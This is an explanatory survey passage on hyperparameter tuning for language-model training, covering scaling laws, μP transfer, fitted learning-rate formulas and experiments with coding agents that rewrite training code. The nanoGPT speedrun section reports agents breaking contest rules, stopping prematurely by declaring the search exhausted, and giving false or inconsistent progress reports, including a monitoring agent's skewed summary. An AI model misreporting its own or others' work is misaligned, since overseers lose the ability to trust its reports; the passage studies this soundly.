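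*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) shows that, in a simplified model of training, greedy control of the learning rate and momentum is optimal if gradients carry no noise or if the loss curves equally in every direction. When noise and unequal curvature occur together, as in most neural networks, short-horizon bias makes the greedy controller cut the learning rate too drastically. (The earlier example with two weights showed a bias without noise because it had no momentum and kept one learning rate for the whole run.) The paper suggests that greedy control might work with very large batches, which reduce the noise, or with optimizers that even out the curvature. Frontier runs use both, so a greedy controller might do better there than on ImageNet, but no one has tested one at large scale.

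In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025) divided a language model's training run into 16 intervals of 77 million tokens. The learning rate could take five values and could only stay constant or fall from one interval to the next. They tested 4,842 schedules and picked the best for each of five run lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one. A controller that always chose what had worked best so far would therefore have chosen wrongly, and even a perfect controller would need to know when the run will end.

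### Scaling laws

People have also found formulas that predict a large run from small ones. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's loss falls smoothly, as a power law, with the number of weights N and training tokens D. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for their 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla and fitted the form

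$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The second term shrinks with more weights and the third with more data. Training compute grows roughly with N × D, so engineers can minimize the formula for a fixed compute budget to find the best model size. Hoffmann's team concluded that N and D should grow in about equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per weight. With 100 times the compute, this means using about ten times the weights and ten times the tokens. Many small studies now follow this rule, including *GradPower* (2025).

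Kaplan's formula had recommended much larger models trained on less data. Hoffmann's team traced part of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which in Kaplan's experiments did not match the length of each run. A poorly tuned setting in the small runs can therefore distort a prediction about the large one. Scaling laws also leave most settings open, because they predict the loss of well-tuned models without providing the learning rate needed to achieve it.

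### How μP keeps updates stable

The best learning rate changes with a network's width, which is the number of units in each layer. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) trained a small image classifier at widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrowest network worked very badly for the widest. The paper's remedy is maximal update parametrization, or μP, a set of rules for adjusting each layer's starting weights and learning rate with width.

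Consider one unit in a hidden layer with n inputs, each of size about 1. At the start, the weights are random with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the unit's sum has a size of about 1 at any width. Adam's first step then moves every weight by η. For the weights feeding a single unit, the sign of each gradient follows the sign of its input, apart from one flip that they all share, so the changes do not cancel. They add up to

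$$\eta\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_j| \approx \eta\,n$$

With η = 0.001, the sum changes by about 0.26 at width 256 and by about 4.1 at width 4,096, where the change is much larger than the starting value. Dividing η by 16 at width 4,096 reduces the change to about 0.26.

The output layer has a second problem, which *Tensor Programs V* illustrates with a tiny network f(x) = VᵀUx that has n hidden units and no nonlinearity. After one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, it computes

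$$f(x) = \Big[(1+\theta^2)\,V^\top U + \theta\,\big(\lVert U\rVert^2 + \lVert V\rVert^2\big)\Big]\,x$$

where θ is a number that depends on the data. The term ‖U‖² is the sum of the squares of U's n weights, each of size about 1, so the output grows in proportion to n. μP divides V's learning rate by n, multiplies U's by n, and cuts V's starting variance from 1/n to 1/n². The contributions of ‖U‖² and ‖V‖² then both come to about θ at every width.

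For a Transformer trained with Adam, the rules are:

| Weights | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | constant | constant | η | η |
| Hidden matrices | 1/n | 1/n | η | η/n |
| Output layer | 1/n | 1/n² | η | η/n |

μP also divides the attention scores by the size of an attention head instead of its square root. In practice, engineers measure n relative to the small model, so that both sets of rules agree at that size.

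Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network would not be enough, because the token embeddings change by the same amount per step at any width, and a rate low enough for the hidden layers would leave the embeddings almost untrained. A wide model under μP can therefore beat a standard one whose overall learning rate is well tuned, as it did at width 8,192 in the paper's tests.

### Tuning at width 256 for a model 16 times as wide

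Suppose engineers tune a Transformer of width 256 to choose settings for one of width 4,096 with the same depth. The small model does best with a learning rate of 0.004. Under μP, the large model's embeddings keep that rate, while its hidden matrices and output layer use 0.004/16 = 0.00025. The standard deviation of the large model's initial weights is 4 times smaller than the small model's in the hidden matrices and 16 times smaller in the output layer.

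Suppose the large run takes 12,800 chip-hours, as Essential AI's largest did. The 64-run grid would then take nearly 820,000 at full size. Cutting the width by a factor of 16 shrinks a hidden matrix by a factor of 256 but an embedding table by only 16, so a whole model might shrink by a factor of about 168. At that ratio, the 64 small runs take about 4,900 chip-hours. Adding the one large run brings the total to about 17,700, 46 times less than the full-size search. If a tenth of the tokens is enough to rank the settings, the small runs take about 490 chip-hours.

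The factor of 168 comes from the largest experiment in *Tensor Programs V*, which used GPT-3's 6.7-billion-weight version, with a width of 4,096. The team tuned a model of width 256 with 40 million weights by random search over six settings, including the learning rate and the scale of the starting weights. It made 350 runs of 4 billion tokens and 117 runs of 16 billion, and 101 of these 467 runs diverged. Taking compute as weights times tokens, the search used this share of the main run's compute:

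$$\frac{40\text{M}\times(350\times4\text{B}+117\times16\text{B})}{6.7\text{B}\times300\text{B}} \approx 0.065$$

The paper rounds the compute used for tuning to 7 percent of a full training run. The same 467 trials at full size would have taken the compute of almost 11 complete runs. The model trained with the tuned settings reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as the 13-billion-weight GPT-3 on most tests.

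Some of the gain may come from other differences between the μP model and the new baseline, rather than from better settings. The baseline mistakenly used an older method of encoding word positions. The μP model diverged repeatedly with 16-bit numbers, so the team trained it with 32-bit numbers, but did not have the resources to retrain the baseline that way. The μP model also used a different learning-rate schedule, which the small-scale search had favoured.

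A smaller test on German–English translation gives firmer evidence. The team compared 64 random trials on a quarter-width model with five trials on the full model, using the same compute, and repeated each search 25 times. Transferring settings from the smaller model with μP gave a median of 35.33 BLEU, compared with 35.00 for direct tuning and 35.40 for the software's default settings, which were presumably heavily hand-tuned. Copying settings without μP made training diverge. With equal numbers of trials, direct tuning was slightly better but used far more compute. Search combined with μP therefore about matched the defaults.

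### Depth, batch size and length of the run

The GPT-3 test changed only the width and the number of tokens. A real scale-up also changes the depth and often the batch size, and researchers have since worked out rules for these. Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to its input. Deeper networks add more of these outputs, so the rules shrink each one:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + m^{-\alpha}F_l(h_l)$$

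Here, m is how many times deeper the network is than the small one. *Don't be lazy* (2025) found that the best learning rate shifted with depth under standard settings, μP and α = ½. The method it introduced, CompleteP, uses α = 1. Mlodozeniec and colleagues could not reproduce the failure at ½ and found that both values worked. They point out that the public CompleteP code treats one of Adam's constants differently from what the CompleteP paper recommends, which might explain part of the disagreement.

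The square-root scaling rule for Adam multiplies the learning rate η by √κ when the batch size grows by a factor of κ. In small batches, noise dominates the gradient, so Adam's steps resemble a random walk that spreads by about η√k after k steps. Training on the same data with a batch κ times as large takes κ times fewer steps, so η must grow by a factor of √κ to keep η√k constant. The weight decay λ should also grow by a factor of √κ in PyTorch's AdamW, which multiplies the decay by the learning rate. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original version, which does not, λ should grow by a factor of κ.

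By the same reasoning, the learning rate should be divided by √κ when a run takes κ times as many steps at a fixed batch size, and this matched the best values in Mlodozeniec's runs almost exactly. An engineer who tunes with 1.6 billion tokens and then trains on 160 billion, with a batch 25 times as large, should multiply the learning rate by √(25/100), or one half. The GPT-3 test used no such correction, although its main run was about 19 times as long as its longest trials. The team saw similar results at 4 and 16 billion tokens, but a search across learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 could easily miss a twofold shift.

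Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the rule only with a cosine schedule. They cite earlier work by Bjorck and others that fitted an exponent between 0.3 and 0.7 rather than fixing it at ½. For a run 100 times longer, exponents in that range reduce the learning rate to between a quarter and a twenty-fifth of its original value.

Weight decay complicates these rules because it changes the size of the weights, and a step of a given size has less effect on large weights than on small ones. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the loss depends mostly on the learning rate divided by the overall size of the weights. When they matched this ratio between runs with very different learning rates, the loss curves typically differed by only a few thousandths, less than the difference between random seeds in a representative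 setup. If this holds for larger models, engineers could tune one ratio instead of two interacting settings.

### A fitted formula that beat μP

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted a formula to measurements instead of deriving one. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, they trained models of 0.55, 1, 2 and 3 billion weights on about 120 billion tokens each, with seven learning rates per size. These were mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. For every size, they fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the learning rate and took its lowest point. They extrapolated the losses to longer runs with a power law, which let them fit the best learning rate as

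$$\eta^* = 38.46\;N^{-0.22}\,D^{-0.35}$$

Doubling the number of weights lowers the fitted learning rate by about 14 percent, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22 percent. Zhou's team then trained models of 4 and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The models with the fitted learning rate scored clearly higher than the μP models on English and Chinese exam questions throughout training.

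Zhou's team ran the largest direct comparison between a fitted formula and μP, and the formula did better. The result isn't conclusive, because the team assembled its μP version from several papers to suit its type of model, and μP is easy to get wrong. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that one small error in scaling an Adam constant made a standard check of the rules fail. Fitting the formula also took far more compute than the GPT-3 search. Measured by weights times tokens, its 28 small runs used about 90 percent as much compute as the 12-billion-weight run, although a developer could reuse the formula for several larger models.

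The two teams also disagree on whether different parts of a network need different learning rates. Zhou and colleagues tuned the rates for the embeddings, the hidden layers, the output layer and the router, which assigns tokens to experts, and gained almost nothing over a single rate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned 13 kinds of module and gained a lot. Mlodozeniec's team searched more settings and used a different architecture, so each result could be right for its own kind of model.

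### What developers disclose about tuning

Frontier developers publish little about how they choose settings. In its 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI withheld the training method but said it had predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Meta fitted its own scaling law to choose the size of Llama 3 405B, which it trained on about 39 tokens per weight, almost twice Chinchilla's ratio. When it released Llama 4 in 2025, Meta described MetaP, a technique for setting learning rates and starting weights layer by layer. It reported that the settings transferred well across width, depth, batch size and number of training tokens, the four dimensions that Mlodozeniec's rules cover, but published no formulas. Neither company said in these accounts whether a program or an engineer had found the settings for the small models.

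Older models were scaled up without such rules. According to *Tensor Programs V*, GPT-3's developers had to lower the learning rate as their models grew, while Google's T5 used the same settings for models from 220 million to 11 billion weights. The paper suggests the difference arose because T5 used Adafactor, which scales each matrix's update to the size of its weights. In a network 16 times as wide, this makes each weight's step about four times smaller. Adam would leave the step unchanged and μP prescribes one 16 times smaller, so Adafactor is closer to μP.

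Academic experiments mostly copy settings and tune only the learning rate. *GradPower* takes its weight decay and AdamW constants from an earlier Llama model and tries six learning rates. Zhou's team likewise fixes the weight decay at 0.1 and varies the learning rate. Any copied setting may be wrong for the new model, but copying makes results easier to compare.

### Automated search on small models

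Engineers can combine search with scaling rules by searching for settings on a small model, then using the rule to adjust them for a larger one. *Tensor Programs V* used random search for the first step, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues have since automated much more of the tuning. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay, initialization scale and Adam constants separately for each of 13 kinds of module, on a model of 50 million weights trained on 1.6 billion tokens. To limit the number of settings, they gave each kind of module one multiplier and each depth another, and multiplied the two.

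The usual search methods struggled with so many settings. Training diverged beyond a boundary that had a complicated shape and lay at very different learning rates for different modules. With random search, most runs diverged unless the ranges were narrowed, and then it missed the best settings. Bayesian optimization also often failed, because its statistical model assumes that the loss varies in a similar way everywhere. A simpler method that makes random changes near the best settings found so far worked. The researchers attribute this to the loss having few suboptimal local minima inside the stable region.

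At the small size, a model with the best single set of values needed 2.3 times as much training to match the model with separate settings. Mlodozeniec and colleagues then applied their rules, without further tuning, to a model of 1.3 billion weights trained on 26 billion tokens, a run about 420 times as large. Training with separate settings was still about 1.3 times as fast. The advantage shrinks with size, and they do not know whether this is because the rules are imperfect or because large models benefit less.

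A faster search would use less compute on the small models. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) gave Hyperband advance guesses about which settings were likely to be good. On recorded training runs, the search stopped after 650 to 850 units of compute with useful guesses and after 1,000 to 1,100 with uninformative or misleading ones, and found settings of about the same quality either way. A scaling rule is an obvious source of such guesses. Researchers can also check a rule directly on small models, though not on a frontier model. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) does this at each larger width by comparing a full sweep with one run that uses settings from a model of width 48.

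Training 1.3 times as fast saves almost a quarter of the compute of the 1.3-billion-weight run, so tuning breaks even at about 100 of the small trials. A run 100 times larger would break even on 100 trials with a saving of only 0.25 percent, because the trials stay the same size.

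## Experiments with language-model agents that rewrite training code

Random search and Bayesian optimization choose values for settings that an engineer listed beforehand. A language model can edit the training program itself, so it can swap the optimizer, redesign a layer or add a part that nobody listed. In 2025 and 2026, several groups let such research agents work for hours or weeks with little supervision. The agents mostly edited code that trains a small network unrelated to the agent's own model, and people kept the best version at the end. Among the four levels of control, this still counts as offline search, even though the agent launches the runs itself.

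### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch in March 2026. It gives a coding agent one GPU and a short program that trains a language model of about 50 million weights. The agent is not allowed to change the file that prepares the data and measures the result. It can change anything in a second file, which holds the network, the optimizer (Muon and AdamW) and the training loop. A person writes the agent's instructions in a third file.

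The agent repeats four steps:

1. It reads the best training script so far and the results of earlier experiments, then edits the script.
2. The new script trains a model from scratch for exactly five minutes.
3. The program measures the model's validation loss.
4. If the loss is lower than the previous best, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards the edit.

Karpathy's setup allows up to 12 experiments an hour, or nearly 100 overnight. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* describes how each improvement becomes a saved version in the code's history.

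The loop scores each model in bits per byte of text, a measure that does not depend on the size of the token vocabulary. A vocabulary of longer tokens needs fewer predictions, but each one is harder, so losses per token aren't comparable between vocabularies. The score divides the total loss by the length of the text:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{total loss}}{\ln 2\times\text{bytes of text}}$$

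Suppose 1,000 bytes of text make 220 tokens and the average loss is 3.1 nats per token. The total loss is 682 nats, or 984 bits, so the model scores 0.984 bits per byte, where lower is better.

The five-minute limit makes very different edits comparable, but it favours those that improve results quickly, just as short unrolls do in meta-training. A smaller network takes faster steps, so it can do better than a larger one after five minutes but worse after a week.

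The score is also noisy, because two runs of the same script with different random seeds end at slightly different losses. Suppose this noise is typically 0.001 and the agent tries 100 edits that make no real difference. The luckiest one will look about 0.0025 better than the original, and the loop will keep it. Later edits then have to beat that lucky score, so the loop may reject a small but real improvement.

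### Agents against classical search

Karpathy's agent reached about 0.978 in fewer than 100 runs. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested whether ordinary search programs could do as well. They gave nine methods 24 hours of training each on one GPU and repeated every search three times. They left out broader systems that evolve whole programs, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

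The classical methods searched over 14 settings, including the depth, the batch size and several learning rates. A script had extracted these settings from Karpathy's code, and people set the range for each. One method, TPE, sorts past trials into good and bad ones and tries settings that are common among the good and rare among the bad. Another, CMA-ES, draws trials from a bell-shaped distribution over the settings, then shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the trials that did best. The language models either chose values for the same 14 settings or edited the code freely.

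| Method | Best score, average of three searches | Runs that ran out of GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Language model editing code (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Language model editing code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

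All the methods started from Karpathy's default script, which scored about 0.991. The gap between Opus and TPE was 0.0002, and the results of the three searches typically varied by about ten times as much, so the two tied. Ferreira and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even a frontier model editing code falls short of the best classical method. The comparison favoured the language models because it did not count the time they took to write their proposals, but it also favoured the classical methods because people had already narrowed their search to sensible ranges.

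Opus could change anything in the script, but it did no better than a program that adjusted 14 numbers. This suggests the extra freedom helped little on this task in 24 hours. The result is weaker evidence about later models, because code editing improved sharply with more capable models. A model with only 0.8 billion weights made almost no progress by editing code.

The language models also made poor use of their own results. Two versions of a method called LLAMBO were given the full history of trials, including the crashes, yet 48 and 61 percent of their runs ran out of memory. Random search, which doesn't use past results, crashed 56 percent of the time.

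The best method, Centaur, combined CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposed every trial, and in 30 percent of them the language model was given the proposal and the state of the search and could replace the proposal. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 133,143 tokens, and the model changed this to 131,072, a power of two that suits the hardware. It also chose a type of attention that uses less memory, and the trial set a new best for the search. But when the 27-billion-weight model controlled 80 percent of the trials, the score worsened to 0.9902, which was worse than CMA-ES alone.

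### A statistical model of past experiments

*Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model, which decides what to search over, with Bayesian optimization, which decides what to try. The language model picks out adjustable parts of the training script and proposes candidates. A Gaussian process fitted to all earlier results rates the candidates, and the system trains the one with the largest expected improvement. When progress stalls, the language model adds or reshapes settings, so a new mechanism becomes another dimension of the search.

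On Karpathy's task, the system lowered the score from 1.0069 to 0.9342, while the plain loop stalled at 0.9767 after about 255 runs. The system's reduction was 2.4 times the plain loop's, which is the paper's headline figure. But in a longer test in the same paper, a plain loop reached about 0.956 after 875 experiments, and the system's reduction was only about 1.4 times as large as that.

Tests that removed one part at a time support the system's design. The search stopped at a worse score when the set of adjustable parts was fixed from the start. It also did worse when the system picked the candidate with the best predicted score and ignored the uncertainty in that prediction.

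The improvements were mostly familiar. The largest, a gain of 0.0275, came from a lookup table that memorizes short sequences of tokens with almost no computation. Others included squared ReLU, which Primer's search had popularized in 2021, and Muon, which was already in the published version of Karpathy's script. Narrowing the network from 768 to 640 units gained 0.0109 because each step took less time and more steps fit in the run. The five-minute limit favors this kind of gain, and a long run might reverse it. The seven listed gains add up to 0.084, more than the system's total gain of 0.073 on that hardware, so they overlap or come from different runs.

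Scores on this task also depend on the hardware, because a faster chip processes more text in five minutes. On a newer B200 chip, the system reached 0.9023 in 59 runs, ahead of the two leading entries on a public leaderboard (0.9264 and 0.9274), but that score can't be compared with results from the older H100 or H200.

Yu and colleagues then trained a language model with 9 billion weights on records of earlier searches, including the reasoning behind each step. In the same system, it reached 0.9788 after 80 rounds, compared with 0.9825 for the same model without this training when it also wrote out its reasoning. A coding model with 30 billion weights reached 0.9801. The gain is small, but the model got better at searching for training methods by learning from earlier searches. Ordinary Bayesian optimization can't carry experience from one problem to the next in this way.

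### Two weeks on the nanoGPT speedrun

Prime Intellect, which trains models and builds tools for this type of research, ran the largest public trial of agents on optimizer design, reported in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The trial used the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest run by Keller Jordan, one of Muon's inventors. In the contest's optimizer track, everyone trains the same 124-million-weight network on the same data, and the winner reaches a target validation loss in the fewest steps. Contestants may change the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and a few other settings. Entries must clear a statistical margin so that nobody can win by rerunning a script until a lucky seed comes up.

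The team ran two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on its idle machines for two weeks. Together they made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. They kept their rules, plans and results in text files so that a fresh copy of the agent could take over when a session grew too long. The trial had four rounds.

| Round | Claude Code, best steps | Codex, best steps |
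|---|---|---|
| First run, each agent searching alone | 3,100 | 3,296 |
| Only new ideas allowed | No gain | No gain |
| Continuation with earlier results | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Second continuation | 2,930 | 2,950 |

Codex improved its first result to 3,205 steps after the agents shared notes on their most promising directions. Before the last round, people had overtaken both agents and lowered the record to 2,990 steps. Claude then reached 2,930, 2 percent fewer, and held the record when Prime Intellect published its account on May 14.

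Seed noise probably doesn't explain the lead. One of Claude's results, at 2,950 steps, was based on 31 runs, and a similar one from Codex was based on eight. A bigger concern is that the contest counts steps and sets no time limit. Both final recipes use SOAP for some of the weights, which adds matrix calculations to each step, so 2 percent fewer steps may not save any time.

The agents also fitted their learning-rate schedules to the contest's target. Claude planned for the learning rate to decay over 3,050 steps, although the model passed the target more than 100 steps earlier. This is within the rules and sensible for this contest, but a developer who wants the lowest loss from a fixed budget would choose a different schedule.

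### Borrowed ideas

In the second round, the agents could test an idea only if it passed a novelty check, and neither improved on the baseline. The team concluded that the agents were very good at searching through optimizer variants, tuning settings and stacking known methods, but struggled to come up with original ideas and depended on new human records to keep improving. One round is a small sample, and most new optimizers that people propose also fail. Still, every gain in the trial came from rounds in which the agents could draw on public work.

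The team traced several of these ideas back to their sources. Claude found NorMuon, which rescales the rows of a matrix after Muon's orthogonalization, in the scripts for other tracks of the contest. It then found MuonEq, which normalizes before orthogonalization, among changes submitted to the public code. Codex tested the two methods about 74 hours apart, although they are closely related. Claude found Contra-Muon, the basis of its record, only because it had stopped working and the team restarted it. The new session downloaded the latest public submissions, which neither agent reliably checked for during a run.

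It is hard to say how much credit the agents deserve for the 2 percent improvement. People invented and published the main components, and the agents found a combination and settings that worked better together. A team of engineers with 14,000 GPU-hours might have found them too, but nobody ran that comparison.

### What the agents needed people for

The team stepped in about 100 times over the two weeks, mostly just to check what an agent was doing, and a monitoring agent later took over that job. The team also stepped in when an agent had broken the contest's rules, fixed on a single method or stopped. One early correction mattered a great deal. The agents had aimed to beat 3,500 steps, and the team had to tell them to keep improving on each new record, as their written instructions already stated.

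Claude often stopped before it was finished. In the first round, it sat idle for about 22 hours because it had declared the search exhausted or was waiting for directions. In one of these stretches, it waited two and a half hours until a person told it to continue, and later rounds brought large improvements. Codex almost never paused, but it could spend hours tuning the same few settings.

The agents also made research errors. They did not always retune the learning rate when they tried a new optimizer, so they may have rejected good methods too early. Both dropped SOAP in the first round, for example, but used it in their final recipes. Codex stopped runs before the learning rate had fully decayed, although optimizer rankings can still change at that point.

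The agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. The team had them test each part of their recipes by leaving it out, which took about 5 percent of the runs. In Claude's last recipe, these tests found harmful parts, and removing them saved about 20 steps, a third of the recipe's final lead over the human record.

The team could not rely on the agents' reports either. Claude falsely wrote that Codex had never repeated its results with different seeds in the second round. The monitoring agent, also a Claude model, put Codex at 3,027 steps when Codex already had a result at 2,949. The monitor explained that Codex had not formally saved that run, but it had counted unsaved runs from Claude. A person who read only these summaries would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which agent was doing better.

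By the break-even rule, a 2 percent saving needs 700,000 GPU-hours of training, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's 2024 model used, to make up for the 14,000 GPU-hours used to find it. This assumes that saving training steps saves compute in the same proportion and that the saving carries over to models thousands of times larger. The trial tested neither assumption, and the second is doubtful because the advantage of matrix optimizers over AdamW shrinks as models grow. However, the team used machines that would otherwise have been idle, and it regards the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

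### Agents that design architectures

Agents have also searched for new network designs. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that proposes a design, trains it, analyses the result and updates its notes for the next attempt. The system searched for new forms of linear attention, a family of designs whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. After 1,773 experiments, the researchers reported 105 state-of-the-art architectures. The best improved on DeltaNet, a hand-designed model, nearly three times as much as Mamba2 did.

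That ratio doesn't show how large the gain is, because three times a small improvement may still be small. With 1,773 attempts, some designs will also look good by luck. The best control would be to train and score 1,773 random variations on DeltaNet in the same way, since random search did surprisingly well in earlier work on architecture search.

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) splits the work between a language-model agent and a conventional search program. The agent writes a good starting network, then marks some parts as slots, with interchangeable modules for each. This defines a bounded space for the search program to explore, a job people used to do by hand. The language models found strong designs quickly but soon stopped improving, and switching to the search program then brought further gains. All five language models could design a good starting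 network, but only the more capable ones could build a usable search space. Ferreira's results on hyperparameters fit the same division of labour, in which the language model contributes general knowledge and the search program keeps track of the results.

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) reports a much longer campaign, in which two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, carried out 10,469 experiments over 27 days on up to 16 GPUs. The agents looked for a network that could recognize collisions in dashcam videos, choosing among six pretrained networks for processing the images, five kinds of layer for combining the frames, and a range of training settings. The best network reached an average precision of 0.9245, where 1 is perfect.

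Li asked whether agents search over architectures or only tune settings. In the experiments Li analysed, the choice of architecture explained 94 percent of the variation in scores, and settings within an architecture explained 6 percent. This shows that architecture mattered on this task, but not that the agents searched well, and random experiments on a second dataset gave a similar result. Some architectures also appeared far more often than others, and with equal numbers of each, architecture's share fell to 50 percent. Most of the effect came from one of the six options on the list, V-JEPA 2, a network pretrained on video, which beat networks pretrained on still images.

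Li also compared the agents with random search. After 50 experiments, the agents had reached 0.985 and random search 0.965. But the agents had run thousands of experiments before these 50, which were their first after people fixed the last software bug. They had already settled on V-JEPA 2, while random search still had to find it. Both scores are also inconsistent with the 0.9245 that Li reports as the best of the whole campaign.

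Li's account is most useful for the bugs it describes. One loaded the wrong split of the data, so the program scored networks on contaminated test examples. Another made the program ignore the loss function the agents specified, and a third made it always combine frames the same way, whatever the agents chose. A fourth caused inputs to be processed differently in evaluation than in training. About 9,000 experiments ran with silent errors like these before people found them. Over three days of repairs, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925.

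The agents handled visible failures well. When a run crashed, the system showed a language model the error message, and 52 of 64 attempted repairs worked the first time. But a misconfigured run returns a plausible number instead of crashing, and the agents kept planning from it. They only wrote configuration files and read scores, so they had no way to check whether the code did what the files specified.

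### AI4AI-Bench

Autoresearch and the speedrun each concern one small language model. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) tests agents on ten research projects with different training methods, such as fine-tuning a model to write code, removing knowledge from a trained model and teaching an image generator to produce more attractive pictures. For each project, an agent has four hours on one B300 GPU to improve the training algorithm. It can run a quick proxy test as often as it likes, but it never sees the final evaluation. The researchers then run the agent's code and the original code from scratch, for up to 12 hours each, and score the resulting models.

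Under this setup, an agent can't pass on weights it trained during its four hours or tune directly to the score that determines its result. In autoresearch, by contrast, the validation score both guides the search and serves as the result.

Matching the original algorithm earns a score of 0.1, and a perfect result earns 1. Above the original, the score is

$$0.1+0.9\times\frac{\text{improvement over the original}}{\text{largest possible improvement}}$$

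One project deletes 70 percent of a language model's weights and bases the score on the logarithm of the model's perplexity. The original code reaches a perplexity of 53.4 (logarithm 3.98), and a perfect model would have a logarithm of zero. An agent that lowers perplexity to 16.2 (logarithm 2.79) has covered 30 percent of the distance to zero and scores 0.37.

Chi's team tested six systems at different levels of reasoning effort, in 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best at 0.250, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.191. In 124 attempts, the code scored below the original, often only slightly. The table shows the three highest and three lowest results of the best configuration, Opus 5 at medium effort.

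| Project | Original code | Agent's code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving Sokoban puzzles (share solved) | 0.170 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Deleting weights (perplexity, lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.4 | 0.413 |
| Following instructions (share followed) | 0.424 | 0.622 | 0.409 |
| Generating molecules (loss, lower is better) | 65.8 | 65.8 | 0.100 |
| Learning mathematics from a teacher model (share correct) | 0.436 | 0.432 | 0.099 |
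| Writing code (share of tests passed) | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.095 |

Much of this configuration's average score comes from two projects, Sokoban and weight deletion. Without them, the average falls from 0.288 to 0.184. The original code for Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, trains a model by reinforcement learning. The agents that solved every puzzle instead generated large numbers of boards, labeled each step with the best move and trained the model to imitate those moves. The rules allowed this, and it was a good way to solve Sokoban. But the method works only where a program can compute the right answers, so it would not improve reinforcement learning for other tasks.

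In the weight-deletion project, one agent added two rounds of training after the deletion to repair the damage. The original method involves no training, so some of the gain came from extra computation. The agent also found a serious bug when its first attempt gave a perplexity of 572, which it traced to a step that overwrote the data meant for the first layer. The agent could tell that 572 was absurd, whereas the silent errors in Li's campaign produced plausible scores.

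A language model could classify the changes in 263 submissions. Of these, 141 changed only how the run went, for example its length, its learning rate or which saved version to keep. The other 122 also changed how the model learns, by altering the loss, the training signal, the update rule or the data. They averaged 0.226, against 0.126 for the rest, or 0.182 against 0.128 without Sokoban. Chi and colleagues point out that stronger systems make such changes more often, so the gap does not measure the benefit of the changes themselves.

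With more reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8 to 64 percent, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. No single system improved steadily. Opus 5 solved every Sokoban puzzle at its three lower levels of effort but only 21 and 23 percent at its two highest. Each configuration attempted each project only once, so a single choice of method on Sokoban moved Opus 5's overall average by more than 0.08, which is more than the gap between the first- and second-placed systems.

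## What the published recipes of large models use

The technical reports that developers publish with their models show which methods engineers trust when a bad choice, such as the wrong optimizer for a run of trillions of tokens, can waste months. By comparison, an agent that breaks the training script of a small language model wastes a few minutes of computing.

*Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses such reports to list the optimizers of well-known language models. The list includes the 28 models ranked highest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, as of 18 May 2026. Wherever the developers had disclosed the optimizer, it was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon, all designed by people.

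### AdamW until 2024, then Muon

Dereich and colleagues give the optimizer for 18 models or model families in a longer table. All twelve from 2024 or earlier, from GPT-3 in 2020 to DeepSeek-V3, were trained with Adam or AdamW. Of the six from 2025 and 2026, four were trained with Muon or a variant of it: Moonshot AI's Moonlight and Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Arcee's Trinity Large. OLMo 2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super were trained with AdamW. None of the 18 used a learned optimizer, such as VeLO, or a rule found by a search program, such as Lion.

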